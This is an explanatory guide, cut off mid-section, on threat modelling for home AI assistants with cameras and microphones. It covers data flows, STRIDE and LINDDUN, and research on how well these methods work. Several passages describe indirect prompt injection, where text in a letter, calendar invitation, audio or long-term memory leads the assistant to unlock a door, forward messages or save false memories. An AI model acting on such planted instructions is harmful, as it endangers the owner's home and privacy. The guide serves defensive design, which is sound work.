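# Threat modelling for consumer AI devices with cameras and microphones: takeover, unauthorised sensor access and prompt injection compared

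## The device, its data flows and the terms of threat modelling

A growing number of household products combine a camera and microphone with a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Examples include smart speakers, smart glasses, talking toys and home robots. The owner speaks to the product or shows it something, and it answers or acts elsewhere, such as by adding a calendar entry, sending a message or turning a lock. Threat modelling means working out what such a product puts at risk, preferably before it ships. The resulting threat model is a written account of what the maker is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it and what the maker does about that.

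Such products are now ordinary purchases. In October, Amazon began selling the Echo Studio with Home Camera, a $249.99 loudspeaker (Amazon, 2026). A customer can hold up a board game and ask for the rules, show it a cereal box to reorder, or view the room from the Alexa app while away. The camera is the only change from the 2025 model, which already had four microphones (Kerns, *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*, 2026). The $99.99 Echo Dot now contains a hub that connects the assistant to lights, locks and thermostats. In June, Meta shipped smart glasses that run on its own Muse Spark model (Dotson, *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark*, 2026). In September, it launched third-generation Ray-Ban glasses and an audio-only pair (Schoon, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*, 2026).

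A European Commission regulation already describes the home assistants in this class, and ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft standard written to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopts that description. It covers products that communicate on the public internet, process requests in natural language and, based on those requests, give access to other services or control connected devices in the home. The description includes neither a camera nor a language model, and adding them changes the threats considerably but leaves the product in the same legal category.

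### The example device

The example device is an invented tabletop assistant with a camera, two microphones, a speaker and a phone app. Its language model runs in the vendor cloud, the maker's servers, which also relay commands and store recordings. The model can call functions, known as tools, that read and add entries in the owner's calendar, read and send messages, switch the lights, lock and unlock the door, take a picture and save a memory to the assistant's long-term memory. A short-range radio in the unit carries the commands to the lights and the lock. An indicator light shows when the unit is recording, and a switch disconnects the microphones and covers the lens.

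The model does not always run in the cloud. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of voice-agent security by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), describes one research system that runs the whole chain on an embedded board, and others that handle easy requests locally and send hard ones to a server. A reviewer of a mixed design has to draw both routes, because the same request may be processed in the house one time and sent to a server the next.

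### One spoken request

Suppose the owner says the wake word, the phrase that starts a request, and then asks the assistant to lock the front door and read out tomorrow's appointments. Each microphone turns the sound into 16,000 numbers a second. The unit keeps the last two seconds in a buffer of about 64 kilobytes per microphone, overwriting old sound with new. A wake-word detector, a small neural network on the unit, scores how closely each short stretch of sound matches the wake word. When the score passes a threshold, the unit turns on its light, opens an encrypted connection to the vendor cloud and sends the buffer and whatever follows, up to the first long pause. Lowering the threshold means the owner has to repeat the wake word less often, but the unit sends more scraps of private talk and television dialogue to the cloud.

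In the vendor cloud, a larger detector scores the clip again. The cloud discards the clip if the second score is too low, and otherwise uses speech recognition to turn it into text. The unit proves its identity with a secret key from set-up, so the cloud can link the request to an account, but the key doesn't identify who in the room was speaking.

The example device passes the model a transcript. Wang and colleagues distinguish this approach from designs in which an adaptor feeds the model a continuous numerical representation of the sound, and from designs that convert sound into discrete units the model handles like words. Reviewers can log a transcript and compare it with what the assistant then did. Designs that feed sound to the model directly leave no transcript unless the maker produces one separately.

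Next, an ordinary program called the prompt assembler builds the prompt, the single sequence of input on which the model works. It combines the maker's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, entries from long-term memory, the last few exchanges and the new transcript. From this prompt, the model produces two tool calls, one to lock the door and one to read the calendar. A tool service checks that each call is well formed and that the account has permission. It then sends the lock command back to the unit, which passes it on by radio.

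The calendar entries return to the assembler, which adds them to the prompt and runs the model again. The prompt now contains text that the owner didn't write, since anyone who can send the owner an invitation can choose its title. The model then produces a sentence, a speech synthesiser converts it to audio, and the speaker plays tomorrow's appointments to everyone within earshot.

### One camera frame

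Now the owner holds a letter up to the lens and asks what the sender wants. The audio travels as before. This time the model calls the tool that takes a picture, the vendor cloud requests a frame from the unit, and the unit turns on its light and sends one still image. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers like those the model uses for words. The model therefore receives the letter and the question in one sequence.

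A camera frame contains everything in front of the lens, including a guest on the sofa or the laptop screen behind the owner. If a letter is in view, the frame contains its text too. Whoever wrote the letter can therefore put text in the prompt by post, without an account or access to the home network.

Frames take another route when the owner opens the live view in the phone app. The unit sends them through a relay in the vendor cloud to the phone, and no model processes them. Who can watch then depends on the account's login, the relay and who else has the password, inside or outside the household.

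### What "always on" means

The phrase covers three behaviours with very different consequences. In local listening, the microphones capture sound all the time and a detector on the unit analyses it without storing it. In buffering, the unit holds the last few seconds of sound in working memory so that it does not miss the beginning of a request. In continuous upload, the unit sends all sound to the vendor cloud, whether or not anyone has addressed the assistant. The example device listens locally and buffers, but does not upload continuously. Its camera works in a similar way. A movement detector on the unit compares successive frames and overwrites them, and the unit uploads a clip of movement only if the owner has switched on an "away" mode.

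ETSI's draft sets a similar limit. A product that monitors sound or video for an event such as a wake word may not send that material over a public network until it has detected the event. A note permits a coarse detection on the device and a further one in the cloud, so a product can comply and still send the vendor clips in which nobody said the wake word. The draft also requires a visible or audible signal whenever processing goes beyond the detection loop, and a way to switch capture off that only a physical control on the device can reverse. Under that last rule, someone who has stolen the owner's password could mute the microphones but not unmute them.

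Press coverage of a change at Amazon shows how easily the meanings are confused. On 28 March 2025 the company withdrew the option to process requests on the device, which had been available on three Echo models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that voice data would go to Amazon's cloud and that Amazon would delete it after processing the request. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* first described the change as sending Amazon "recordings of every command", which is accurate. It then described the change as giving Amazon "access to everything they say", which would mean continuous upload, whereas the change concerned requests.

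A reviewer can test the difference by measuring network traffic. Thirty requests a day, each seven seconds long with the buffer included, come to 210 seconds of sound. A full day has 86,400 seconds, so continuous upload would produce roughly four hundred times as much audio traffic at the same compression. This test could miss a unit that transcribed speech locally and sent only the text, because a day's conversation could fit in a few dozen kilobytes.

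### The data flow diagram

A data flow diagram shows the parts of a system, the flows between them and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The diagram should show the system as it runs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against modelling the simplified version in the design documents, and asks teams to trace how the system builds its prompts, which outside data it takes in, which tools it can call and where a human must approve an action.

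ETSI's example diagram has five components: the assistant's hardware, another product's hardware, a phone app, a cloud service and a gateway. This is enough detail to discuss encryption and login, but too little for prompt injection, because everything between the transcript and the tool call happens inside the single box for the cloud. The diagram of the example device shows the parts of the vendor cloud separately, as P4 to P9.

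Parts:

- P1. The room, with the people in it and everything the lens and microphones can pick up.
- P2. The unit: camera, microphones, speaker, detectors, buffer and radio.
- P3. The phone app.
- P4. The account and relay service, which handles logins, live view and software updates.
- P5. The recordings store.
- P6. The prompt assembler, with speech recognition in front of it.
- P7. The language model.
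- P8. The long-term memory.
- P9. The tool service.
- P10. The calendar and message services, which other companies run.
- P11. The lights and the door lock.

Flows, with the trust boundaries (T1 to T6) that they cross:

- F1. Sound and light, from P1 to P2. Crosses T1, between the room and the unit.
- F2. Audio clips and frames, from P2 to P4. Crosses T2, between the home and the vendor cloud.
- F3. Copies of clips and frames, from P4 to P5.
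- F4. Clips and frames for the current request, from P4 to P6. Crosses T3, prompt assembly.
- F5. Memories from P8, and calendar entries and messages from P10 by way of P9, into P6. Crosses T3.
- F6. The finished prompt, from P6 to P7.
- F7. Tool calls, from P7 to P9. Crosses T4, between the model's text and real actions.
- F8. New memories, from P9 to P8.
- F9. Requests to read or write, from P9 to P10. Crosses T5, between the maker's parts and other companies' products.
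- F10. Commands for the camera, lights and lock, from P9 through P4 to P2. Crosses T2.
- F11. Radio commands, from P2 to P11. Crosses T5.
- F12. The spoken answer, from P7 through P4 to P2 and into the room. Crosses T2 and T1.
- F13. Logins, settings, live view and stored recordings, between P3 and P4. Crosses T6, between the phone app and the vendor cloud.
- F14. Software updates and settings, from P4 to P2. Crosses T2.
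- F15. Invitations and messages from outsiders, into P10. The maker controls nothing on this flow.

Most of these boundaries have familiar access controls. At T2 the unit and the cloud prove their identities with keys, and at T6 the owner logs in. T1 has no access control, because the product would be useless if people had to log in before it could hear them. Older diagrams lack T3, the boundary where the prompt is assembled. Microsoft calls prompt assembly "a first-class security boundary" and places the danger in fetching, transforming, storing and reusing context, where assumptions about trust accumulate unnoticed. For example, if a sentence from a stranger's message passes through F8 into long-term memory, it can come back through F5 a week later, looking like something the household said. The sentence's origin is lost at T3 unless the assembler labels each piece of context with its origin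 and the later parts act on that label.

### Why the lens and the microphone are entry points for commands

An entry point is any place where outside input reaches the device or its services. A conventional program has entry points too, but it keeps the input separate from its instructions. The standard comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the command's structure before any input arrives, so the database can only treat the input as a value.

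A language model has no equivalent. At each step it computes a probability for the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The maker's instructions, the owner's request and the text of the letter are all tokens in this sequence, and the formula has no separate input for which of them carry authority. A marker such as "the following is only data" is also a run of tokens, so it shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that the problem may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone without those privileges can induce to act on their behalf.

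Developers can make an attack harder by training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and by marking outside content so that the model can tell it apart more often. But as David C points out, the model's underlying mechanism does not distinguish between instructions and data. The separation these measures add is therefore unreliable, even if it usually holds.

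Conventional input checks help little here. ETSI's draft requires products to validate outside input, and gives the example of a year-of-birth field that accepts only whole numbers between 1900 and the present. No such rule exists for speech, since "unlock the door" is valid input whether the owner says it or an actor says it on television. Wang and colleagues point out that hearing a sentence does not establish where it came from, whether the speaker meant it for the assistant, or whether that source may give the order.

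Recognising the owner's voice would solve part of this problem, but it would not help with the letter, because the owner really did make the request and the foreign instruction arrived inside the material that the request was about. The same is true of a poster in the background of a frame or a voice message that the owner asks to hear. Models that take images and sound interpret them jointly with text, so any of these can influence what the assistant does. Commands as well as data can therefore enter through the camera and microphone, and the harm a command can do depends on the tools behind T4. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool, including the one that unlocks the door on the example device.

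### Three categories of threat

In a takeover (category A), an attacker can run code on the device or command it as its owner or maker could. The attacker might exploit a flaw in the device's software, log in with the owner's password or gain control of the update service. The category is defined by how much control the attacker has, and that control usually lasts until somebody notices and removes it.

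Unauthorised sensor access (category B) means that someone obtains camera or microphone data when the owner or anyone recorded has not agreed to let them have it. This can happen without a break-in, for example when an employee of the manufacturer opens a stored clip without permission, or when a former partner still has access through the app. A disclosure that the owner approved also falls in this category if a guest in the recording did not agree to it.

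Prompt injection (category C) is content from an outsider that a language model treats as instructions. It is indirect when the model processes the content while serving the user, as with the letter or the calendar invitation. Every part of the system may be working as designed, with no leaked password, no software flaw in the usual sense, and a tool call made by the legitimate model under the legitimate account. Takeover and unauthorised sensor access are outcomes of an attack, whereas prompt injection is a method, so a single attack can belong to more than one category.

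### The four questions

Threat modelling is built around four questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by a group of practitioners, lists them in *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did "a good enough job". Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) words the last question as "Did we do a good job?" The word "enough" is useful for a device with a language model because it prompts the team to set a standard short of perfection.

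The diagram above answers most of the first question, but the team still has to name the assets, meaning anything whose loss, exposure or misuse would cause harm, including data, functions and people's safety. For the second question, the team goes through the parts and flows, often with a checklist such as STRIDE for security or LINDDUN for privacy, and writes down an attack path for each threat. An attack path is the ordered steps from an attacker's starting position to the harm. For example, a reviewer can check each step of "A former partner opens the app with the old password and watches the live view through F13", whereas "Someone hacks the camera" is too vague to be an attack path.

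The third question calls for mitigations, measures that make a threat less likely or less harmful. They are easiest to add while the design can still change, so Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* has teams document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions in the design phase. The fourth question concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations. A named person accepts or refuses this risk, and must be free to refuse it. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, the system may be a poor use of a language model. For the example device, the named person has to decide whether the assistant should be able to unlock the door at all.

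## How to list the threats

A team can list threats in four steps. It writes down the assets, then the people who could harm those assets or be harmed. Next, it goes through every part and flow of the data flow diagram with a checklist, and finally it builds attack trees for the worst outcomes. The first two steps make the checklist more useful. The team can learn little from "information disclosure" beside the camera stream until it knows that the stream can show a cleaner at work and that her employer has the app.

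### Assets

ETSI's draft standard for home assistants separates data assets, which the product processes, from function assets, which the product performs. It lists 24 kinds of data and nine kinds of function, and the example device has most of them. The device's data includes private audio and video, calendar entries, contacts, passwords and keys, logs, software packages and the control data for the lock. Its functions include sensing the room, sending and changing data, presenting data to a user, and operating the lights and the lock.

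The split is useful because an attacker can reach one kind of asset through the other. The draft points out that data can control functions, that functions can create or delete data, and that a function's program code is itself data. A team that listed only data would treat the calendar as private information, and might not notice that a calendar entry can trigger a tool call. Writing the harm next to each asset also helps. A reviewer who sees only "private video" can't tell whether the worry is a burglar checking for an empty house or a stranger watching someone undress.

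ETSI's entry for "social interactive data", which is easy to overlook, covers a child's conversations, pictures and media. The definition mentions connected toys, but a tabletop assistant in a kitchen collects the same material, whether or not its maker designed it for children.

ETSI's lists have no entries for several things that a language model adds. Microsoft recommends counting user trust, correct responses and the integrity of an agent's actions as assets. For the example device, the team would add:

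- Long-term memory. The closest ETSI entry is personal notes, which the user fills in, but here the model writes the entries.
- The assembled prompt, with the maker's standing instructions and any labels that show where each piece of context came from.
- Correct answers, and the owner's trust in them. An owner who asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together may act on the answer without checking it.
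- The match between what the owner asked for and what the assistant does. The lock can work perfectly and still open because of a sentence in a letter.
- The say that guests, children and workers have over recordings of themselves.

### People

ETSI's threat table lists its actors only as "a threat actor", "a user" or "an incident". That may suit a standard that covers many products, but a team writing attack paths needs to know where each person starts. Most people around a home device could both cause harm and suffer it, so the team should consider both possibilities for everyone.

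| Person | Starting position | Harm they could cause | Harm they could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | An internet connection and lists of leaked passwords | Commands the unit, copies recordings | None to plan for |
| Sender of a letter, invitation or message | The owner's address or phone number | Puts instructions for the model in the text | The owner's assistant stores what they wrote |
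| Partner or former partner | The app password, knowledge of the household's habits | Watches the live view, reads messages, operates the lock | The other partner does the same to them |
| Guest | Presence in the room | Speaks commands, shows text to the lens | The unit records them without their knowledge |
| Child | Daily conversation with the assistant | Unlocks the door or sends a message by accident | Confides in the assistant, follows a wrong answer |
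| Domestic worker | Hours alone with the unit | Speaks commands, tampers with the unit | The employer watches them and keeps the recordings |
| Employer in the home | The owner's account | Watches a worker, uses clips against them | Every harm that an owner can suffer |
| Maker's staff and contractors | Access to recordings, logs or updates | Open clips out of curiosity, alter an update | An attacker steals their login and acts in their name |

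A generic list is most likely to leave out the employer as a threat, because such lists treat the device's owner as the person to protect. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead models threats from the worker's side, using interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK that averaged 74 minutes each. Eligible roles included nannies, carers and cleaners. All participants regularly dealt with at least one smart camera or speaker with AI features in an employer's home and another in their own, so they knew what it was like to be recorded and, in most cases, to control the settings.

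The resulting model has four kinds of adversary: employers who own and administer the devices, the agencies that place workers, household members with more technical control, and the platforms that store recordings and turn them into alerts and logs. It also counts a worker's reputation and job security as assets. Some participants worried that an employer could use a camera's crying alerts to measure how quickly they responded to a baby. One described a colleague whose employer saw her on camera using her phone and slapped her.

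An agency never touches the device, so an analyst tracing a data flow diagram would miss it. But participants described agencies as part of the problem. Contracts used words such as "CCTV" without mentioning sound detection or how long the employer would keep the footage. Several workers felt unable to refuse a placement with intrusive cameras because they feared losing their job or their visa. The agency therefore belongs in the threat model among the conditions that make an employer's misuse more likely and harder to challenge.

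Some participants had also found earlier workers' voice histories stored on an employer's smart speaker. One asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" The example device's long-term memory might likewise keep a former cleaner's name and working hours after she leaves, and she has no account that would let her see or delete them.

Not all participants wanted the cameras removed. Many said footage could settle a dispute or show that they had done their work, and some employers moved a camera when a worker asked. The evidence is limited to what workers told He and colleagues, who interviewed no employers or agencies, inspected no devices, and do not claim that the results hold for all smart home technology. This evidence is enough to list an adversary, because listing one requires only a plausible case, but it can't show how common the behaviour is.

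### Walking the diagram with STRIDE

STRIDE is Microsoft's checklist of six threat types, which apply to different parts of a system. In the version that Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, only spoofing and repudiation apply to people and outside systems. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores. All six types apply to running programs.

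For the example device, this makes 93 questions. The room and the outside products (P1, P10 and P11) account for six, the six programs (P2, P3, P4, P6, P7 and P9) for 36, the two stores (P5 and P8) for six, and the fifteen flows for 45. Many take only seconds to answer. A team can answer a question once for several parts of the same type that face the same threats, a shortcut known as reduction in STRIDE's documentation.

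The table below works through three places. For the camera stream it includes the programs at both ends, so all six types apply.

| STRIDE type | Camera stream, from unit to phone | Vendor cloud | Prompt assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: passing as someone else | A fake server passes as the vendor cloud and receives the frames | Someone logs in as the owner with a stolen password | A sentence in a letter passes for one of the maker's instructions |
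| Tampering: changing data or code | Someone replaces the live view with old footage of an empty room | An intruder alters a software update | A message leads the model to save a false memory |
| Repudiation: being able to deny an action | A household member watches, and no log shows who it was | An employee opens a clip through a shared staff account | The log shows that the owner's account unlocked the door, but not the invitation that caused it |
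| Information disclosure: obtaining private data | A former partner watches the live view | A stranger downloads clips from the recordings store | A message leads the model to send its author the owner's calendar |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable | Someone jams the Wi-Fi before a burglary | An outage stops the app and the assistant from operating the lock | A very long message crowds the owner's request out of the prompt |
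| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Someone sends a malformed frame that runs code on the relay | A support worker who may only reset passwords finds a way to send commands | Someone who can only send invitations gets the use of the lock |

In the column for prompt assembly, five of the six entries describe prompt injection, and a single attack can fit several of them. Suppose a stranger sends an invitation whose title contains instructions for the assistant to forward the owner's messages, save a false memory and unlock the door. The assistant treats the title as an instruction from someone with authority, which is spoofing. Saving the false memory is tampering, and forwarding the messages is information disclosure. Unlocking the door is elevation of privilege, since the stranger could originally only send an invitation. The log records each step under the owner's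 account, so the stranger can deny involvement, which is repudiation.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, ties each risk to one or more STRIDE types and, where possible, to a category in a list made for language models. A team can likewise keep one entry per attack path and write all the relevant types beside it. Asking the owner to confirm what the assistant is about to do would interrupt most of the five threats from the invitation, so listing them separately would make them look like five problems that each need their own fix.

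STRIDE is also weak here because it names what an attacker achieves and leaves the analyst to work out how. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection will not think of it after reading "Elevation of privilege at P6".

### LINDDUN on the vendor cloud

Security checklists ask whether someone broke a rule about access. They have little to offer when the person watching has every permission, as the employer does. LINDDUN, a privacy checklist from researchers at KU Leuven, asks what the system does to the person whose data it holds. Its name comes from the initials of seven threat types. Here they are for the vendor cloud, with a cleaner who comes on Tuesdays as the person recorded:

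- Linking. The times on separate clips add up to a record of when she arrives, rests and leaves.
- Identifying. A clip in which the owner greets her by name attaches that name to all the others.
- Non-repudiation. A clip proves that she used her phone at work, and she can't deny it.
- Detecting. The mere existence of a clip from 3 p.m. shows that someone was in the house, even to a person who can't open it.
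- Data disclosure. The vendor cloud keeps a whole frame with her in the background, although the owner only asked about a letter.
- Unawareness and unintervenability. Nobody told her about the long-term memory, and she has no way to correct it.
- Non-compliance. The maker keeps her recordings for longer than its privacy notice or the law allows.

The two checklists conflict over deniability. STRIDE treats a person's ability to deny an action as a threat and a good log as the remedy, while LINDDUN treats the inability to deny something as a threat, which the same log may cause. For example, a log of which account opened which clip protects the cleaner, but a log of every movement she made exposes her. The team has to decide whose actions each log records and who may read it.

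### Lists made for AI systems

Lists of known attacks on AI systems help identify attack methods that STRIDE doesn't specify. They work best as a check for missed threats after the analyst has gone through the diagram.

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides a system of AI agents into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. The evaluation and observability layer helps with the example device because the diagram has no part for logs or monitoring. A team that went through only P1 to P11 would never ask what happens if an attacker floods the logs or words an instruction so that a monitoring program overlooks it.

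MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. It includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. It is most useful for turning a vague entry in the threat list into an attack path, because the team can use its stages to work out what the attacker does before and after the prompt injection.

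Two lists of software weaknesses from OWASP, a non-profit organisation, apply here. The 2025 Top 10 for language model applications begins with prompt injection. It also includes excessive agency, meaning a model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, and misinformation, which threatens the owner's trust in the answers. The Top 10 for agentic applications, from December 2025, adds memory and context poisoning, misuse of legitimate tools and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. An analyst who asks of P9 "does the model need this tool at all?" is applying the entry on excessive agency.

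### The twelve threats

The team merges duplicates and sets aside outages and other faults outside the three categories, which leaves twelve threats for the example device.

Takeover:

- A1. An attacker logs in to the owner's account with a stolen, guessed or reused password.
- A2. An attacker exploits a software flaw in the unit from the home network or from within radio range.
- A3. An attacker gains control of the vendor cloud or its update service and commands many units.
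- A4. An attacker with physical access alters the unit before sale, at resale or in the home.

Unauthorised sensor access:

- B1. A person with access to the app, such as a former partner or an employer, watches, listens to or replays people without their agreement.
- B2. An employee or contractor of the maker opens recordings without permission.
- B3. A leak or fault in the vendor cloud gives recordings to strangers.
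- B4. The unit mistakes other sounds for the wake word and uploads a private conversation.

Prompt injection:

- C1. An outsider puts instructions in text that the camera captures, such as a letter or a poster.
- C2. An outsider speaks or plays instructions that the microphones pick up.
- C3. An outsider puts instructions in a calendar invitation or message that the model reads.
- C4. An outsider gets instructions saved to long-term memory, where they affect later requests.

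Each threat still needs an attack path through the numbered flows. The former cleaner's voice history falls under B1 because the employer can replay it through the app.

### Attack trees for the worst outcomes

A team using a checklist takes a part of the system and asks what could go wrong there. To build an attack tree, the team instead works backwards from a harm. It writes the harm at the top and lists what could cause it underneath, noting whether any one cause is enough or the attacker needs all of them. It then does the same for each cause until it reaches steps that someone could actually take.

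For the example device, one of the worst outcomes is that a stranger opens the front door. Any one of these would be enough:

- The stranger commands the lock as the owner, using the owner's password (A1).
- The stranger runs code on the unit, which sends radio commands to the lock (A2 or A4).
- The stranger controls the vendor cloud, which passes commands to the unit (A3).
- The stranger gets the model to call the unlock tool. This needs all of the following:
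  - Instructions reach the prompt through the camera, the microphones, an invitation or message, or long-term memory (C1, C2, C3 or C4).
  - The model follows them.
  - The tool service unlocks the door without asking anyone to confirm.

The tree contains eight routes to the open door, four through takeover and four through prompt injection. All four injection routes need the tool service to act without confirmation, so a working confirmation step blocks all four, however persuasive the letter or the invitation is. Training the model better would only make it comply less often. The tree also shows that if the owner confirms in the app, an attacker who has the owner's password (A1) can confirm too.

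Threats B1 to B4 do not appear in this tree. The team needs another tree for them, whose top item might be "someone secretly watches the household for weeks". Trees take time to draw, and a team that draws one for every threat will probably give up before it reaches the important ones.

### How well the methods work

Researchers have tested STRIDE in controlled studies, mostly with students. They usually report two figures. Precision is the share of the listed threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the applicable threats that the team found:

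precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + overlooked)

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three annual courses. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a publishing system with almost no security measures. On average, a team found 21 correct threats, listed five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with logins and permissions, and their results were slightly worse.

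Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested two ways of doing the walk. One examines each part by itself, and the other examines pairs of interacting parts. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, using a home monitoring system similar to the example device, with sensors, a gateway, a cloud service and a phone app.

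| Study | Participants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students in 10 teams | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students in 4 teams | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 students | 0.62 for single parts, 0.58 for pairs | About 0.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students in 22 teams | 0.40 for single parts, 0.43 for pairs | Not measured |

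The recall of about 0.5 comes from Tuma's thesis, *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2018). Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the two ways of going through the diagram, so a team can choose whichever it finds easier. Precision was low in the replication partly because at least one team in each group listed many threat types without describing how the threats would occur. The researchers marked these entries as wrong, and such entries would deserve to be marked wrong in a real review too. One team produced seven correct threats and 63 incorrect ones.

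Recall varied widely between teams. In the first study, one team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. The number of correct threats did not rise with the time a team spent, though teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more. The researchers also got the impression that students did not realise how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is poor evidence that its list is complete.

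Teams found some types of threat harder to identify than others. In the first study, repudiation was the only type with about as many incorrect entries as correct ones, and teams overlooked almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found. In the replication, teams identified few repudiation or elevation threats, about two per team on average. Missing these last two types is a problem for a home camera, because repudiation threats affect whether anyone can later show who watched, and elevation of privilege includes attacks in which a stranger's invitation opens the door.

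These figures could be too pessimistic for a professional team, since the participants were students and most were new to the method. But experience may help less than expected. In two industrial case studies, *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, found that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

The figures could also be too optimistic for a device with a language model. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked if it applied to the system and appeared in STRIDE's published catalogue of threat trees, but not in the team's report. Threats missing from the catalogue therefore couldn't count as overlooked, and the catalogue is older than assistants built on language models. A team could list none of the threats from C1 to C4 and still get a perfect score.

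The industrial studies also support starting with assets. They compared ordinary STRIDE with a variant that considers risk from the start and concentrates on the most important threats. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but found twice as many high-priority ones with the variant. Tuma's thesis warns that the variant takes deliberate shortcuts and doesn't suit a team that wants full coverage. The four steps in this section are a compromise. The lists of assets and people focus the team early on what matters most, and the 93 questions make it look at the dull parts as well.

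### Threat lists written by language models

A language model can produce a plausible threat list in a minute, whereas students in the first study took about half an hour to find each correct threat. The studies from 2025 and 2026 show why the speed of making a list is a poor indication of how many of the threats it covers.

*AegisShield* (2025) presents a tool that has a model write three threats for each STRIDE type, or 18 per run. The paper compares 540 threats per case study, generated over repeated runs, with threat models written by experts. The experts listed many threats of tampering and denial of service but few of repudiation. The tool listed exactly 90 of each type because its instructions fixed the number. The even spread makes the list look thorough, but it doesn't show how the product's threats are distributed. A team that uses a model should let it return no threats for a type,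 and should require an attack path through named parts and data flows for every threat it does return.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests a narrower skill, which is naming the STRIDE type of a known threat. The test uses six threats to 5G mobile networks, chosen to cover all six types. Some of the models had extra training on security and telecommunications text, and others were general-purpose. Six threats is a small sample, and classifying a described threat is easier to score than finding an undocumented one. The invitation attack also shows that a threat may fit several STRIDE types.

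Models improve quickly, so a team should test the one it has. The team could give the model a diagram of an older product and count how many of that product's known incidents the model's list of threats covers. The company's unpublished bug reports make a better test than well-publicised incidents, which may have been in the model's training data. It is safest to use the model as an additional check after people have made their own list. If the team reads the model's list first, it may spend the meeting correcting that list and not look for threats the list omits.

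### When to stop

No method tells a team that its list is complete. Tuma's review of 26 threat analysis methods found that many give no guarantee of completeness, so a stopping rule has to rest on what the team has covered and on how much further searching turns up. For the example device, the team can stop when all of these are true:

- Each of the 93 questions has a threat or a one-line reason why none applies.
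- Each asset and each person appears in at least one threat, or has a written reason for not appearing.
- A second reviewer, working alone from the same diagram, adds no threat that could cause serious harm.

The second reviewer also makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose one person lists 14 threats, the other lists 12, and eight are on both lists. The second person found eight of the first person's 14, a recall of about 57 per cent. If the same recall holds for threats that neither list shares, the 12 represent 57 per cent of the total, which is therefore about 21:

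total ≈ (14 × 12) / 8 = 21

Together the two lists contain 18 different threats, so about three are missing. The calculation, which biologists also use to estimate fish populations, assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. In the student experiments, teams tended to find and neglect the same types of threat, which suggests that these assumptions don't hold. Shared blind spots make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the team should assume that at least three threats are missing. Choosing a second reviewer with a different background, such as someone who has worked with survivors of domestic abuse, makes the overlap a better guide to how many threats are missing.

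A reviewer can find a missing threat just by applying the rule about assets. Suppose the first draft ends at C3. The reviewer checks the asset list and finds that no threat mentions long-term memory. Each flow looked harmless when the team checked it separately, since saving a memory and reading one back are both normal operations. The reviewer then traces the memory back along F8 to the model and the strangers' messages it reads, and adds C4.

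Teams discover other omissions only after finishing the list, through a bug report, a penetration test or an incident at another company. The reviewer should look for an entry that covers the event and, if there isn't one, identify the checklist question that should have produced it. The team may have answered that question with "does not apply", in which case it should check its other answers of that kind. If no question would have produced the entry, the checklist needs a new one.

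## Takeover: how attackers gain command of the device

Threats A1 to A4 all give someone else command of the unit, but they start in different places: the owner's password, the unit's software, the vendor cloud, or the unit itself before it reaches the home. The defences depend on two checks that are easy to confuse: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether that person or machine may carry out the requested action. If every key card in a hotel opened every room, the locks would still reject cards from other hotels, so authentication would work, but the locks would provide no useful authorisation.

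For the example device, the vendor cloud should carry out a request only if three conditions hold:

allow = valid(credential) AND account(credential) ∈ accounts(unit) AND action ∈ permitted(account)

A credential is anything that proves identity, such as a password, a token or a secret key. The first condition is authentication, and the other two are authorisation. An attacker with a stolen password (A1) meets all three. In the best-documented cases of A3, makers checked the first condition but not the second.

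### A1: the owner's password

An attack path for A1 on the example device looks like this:

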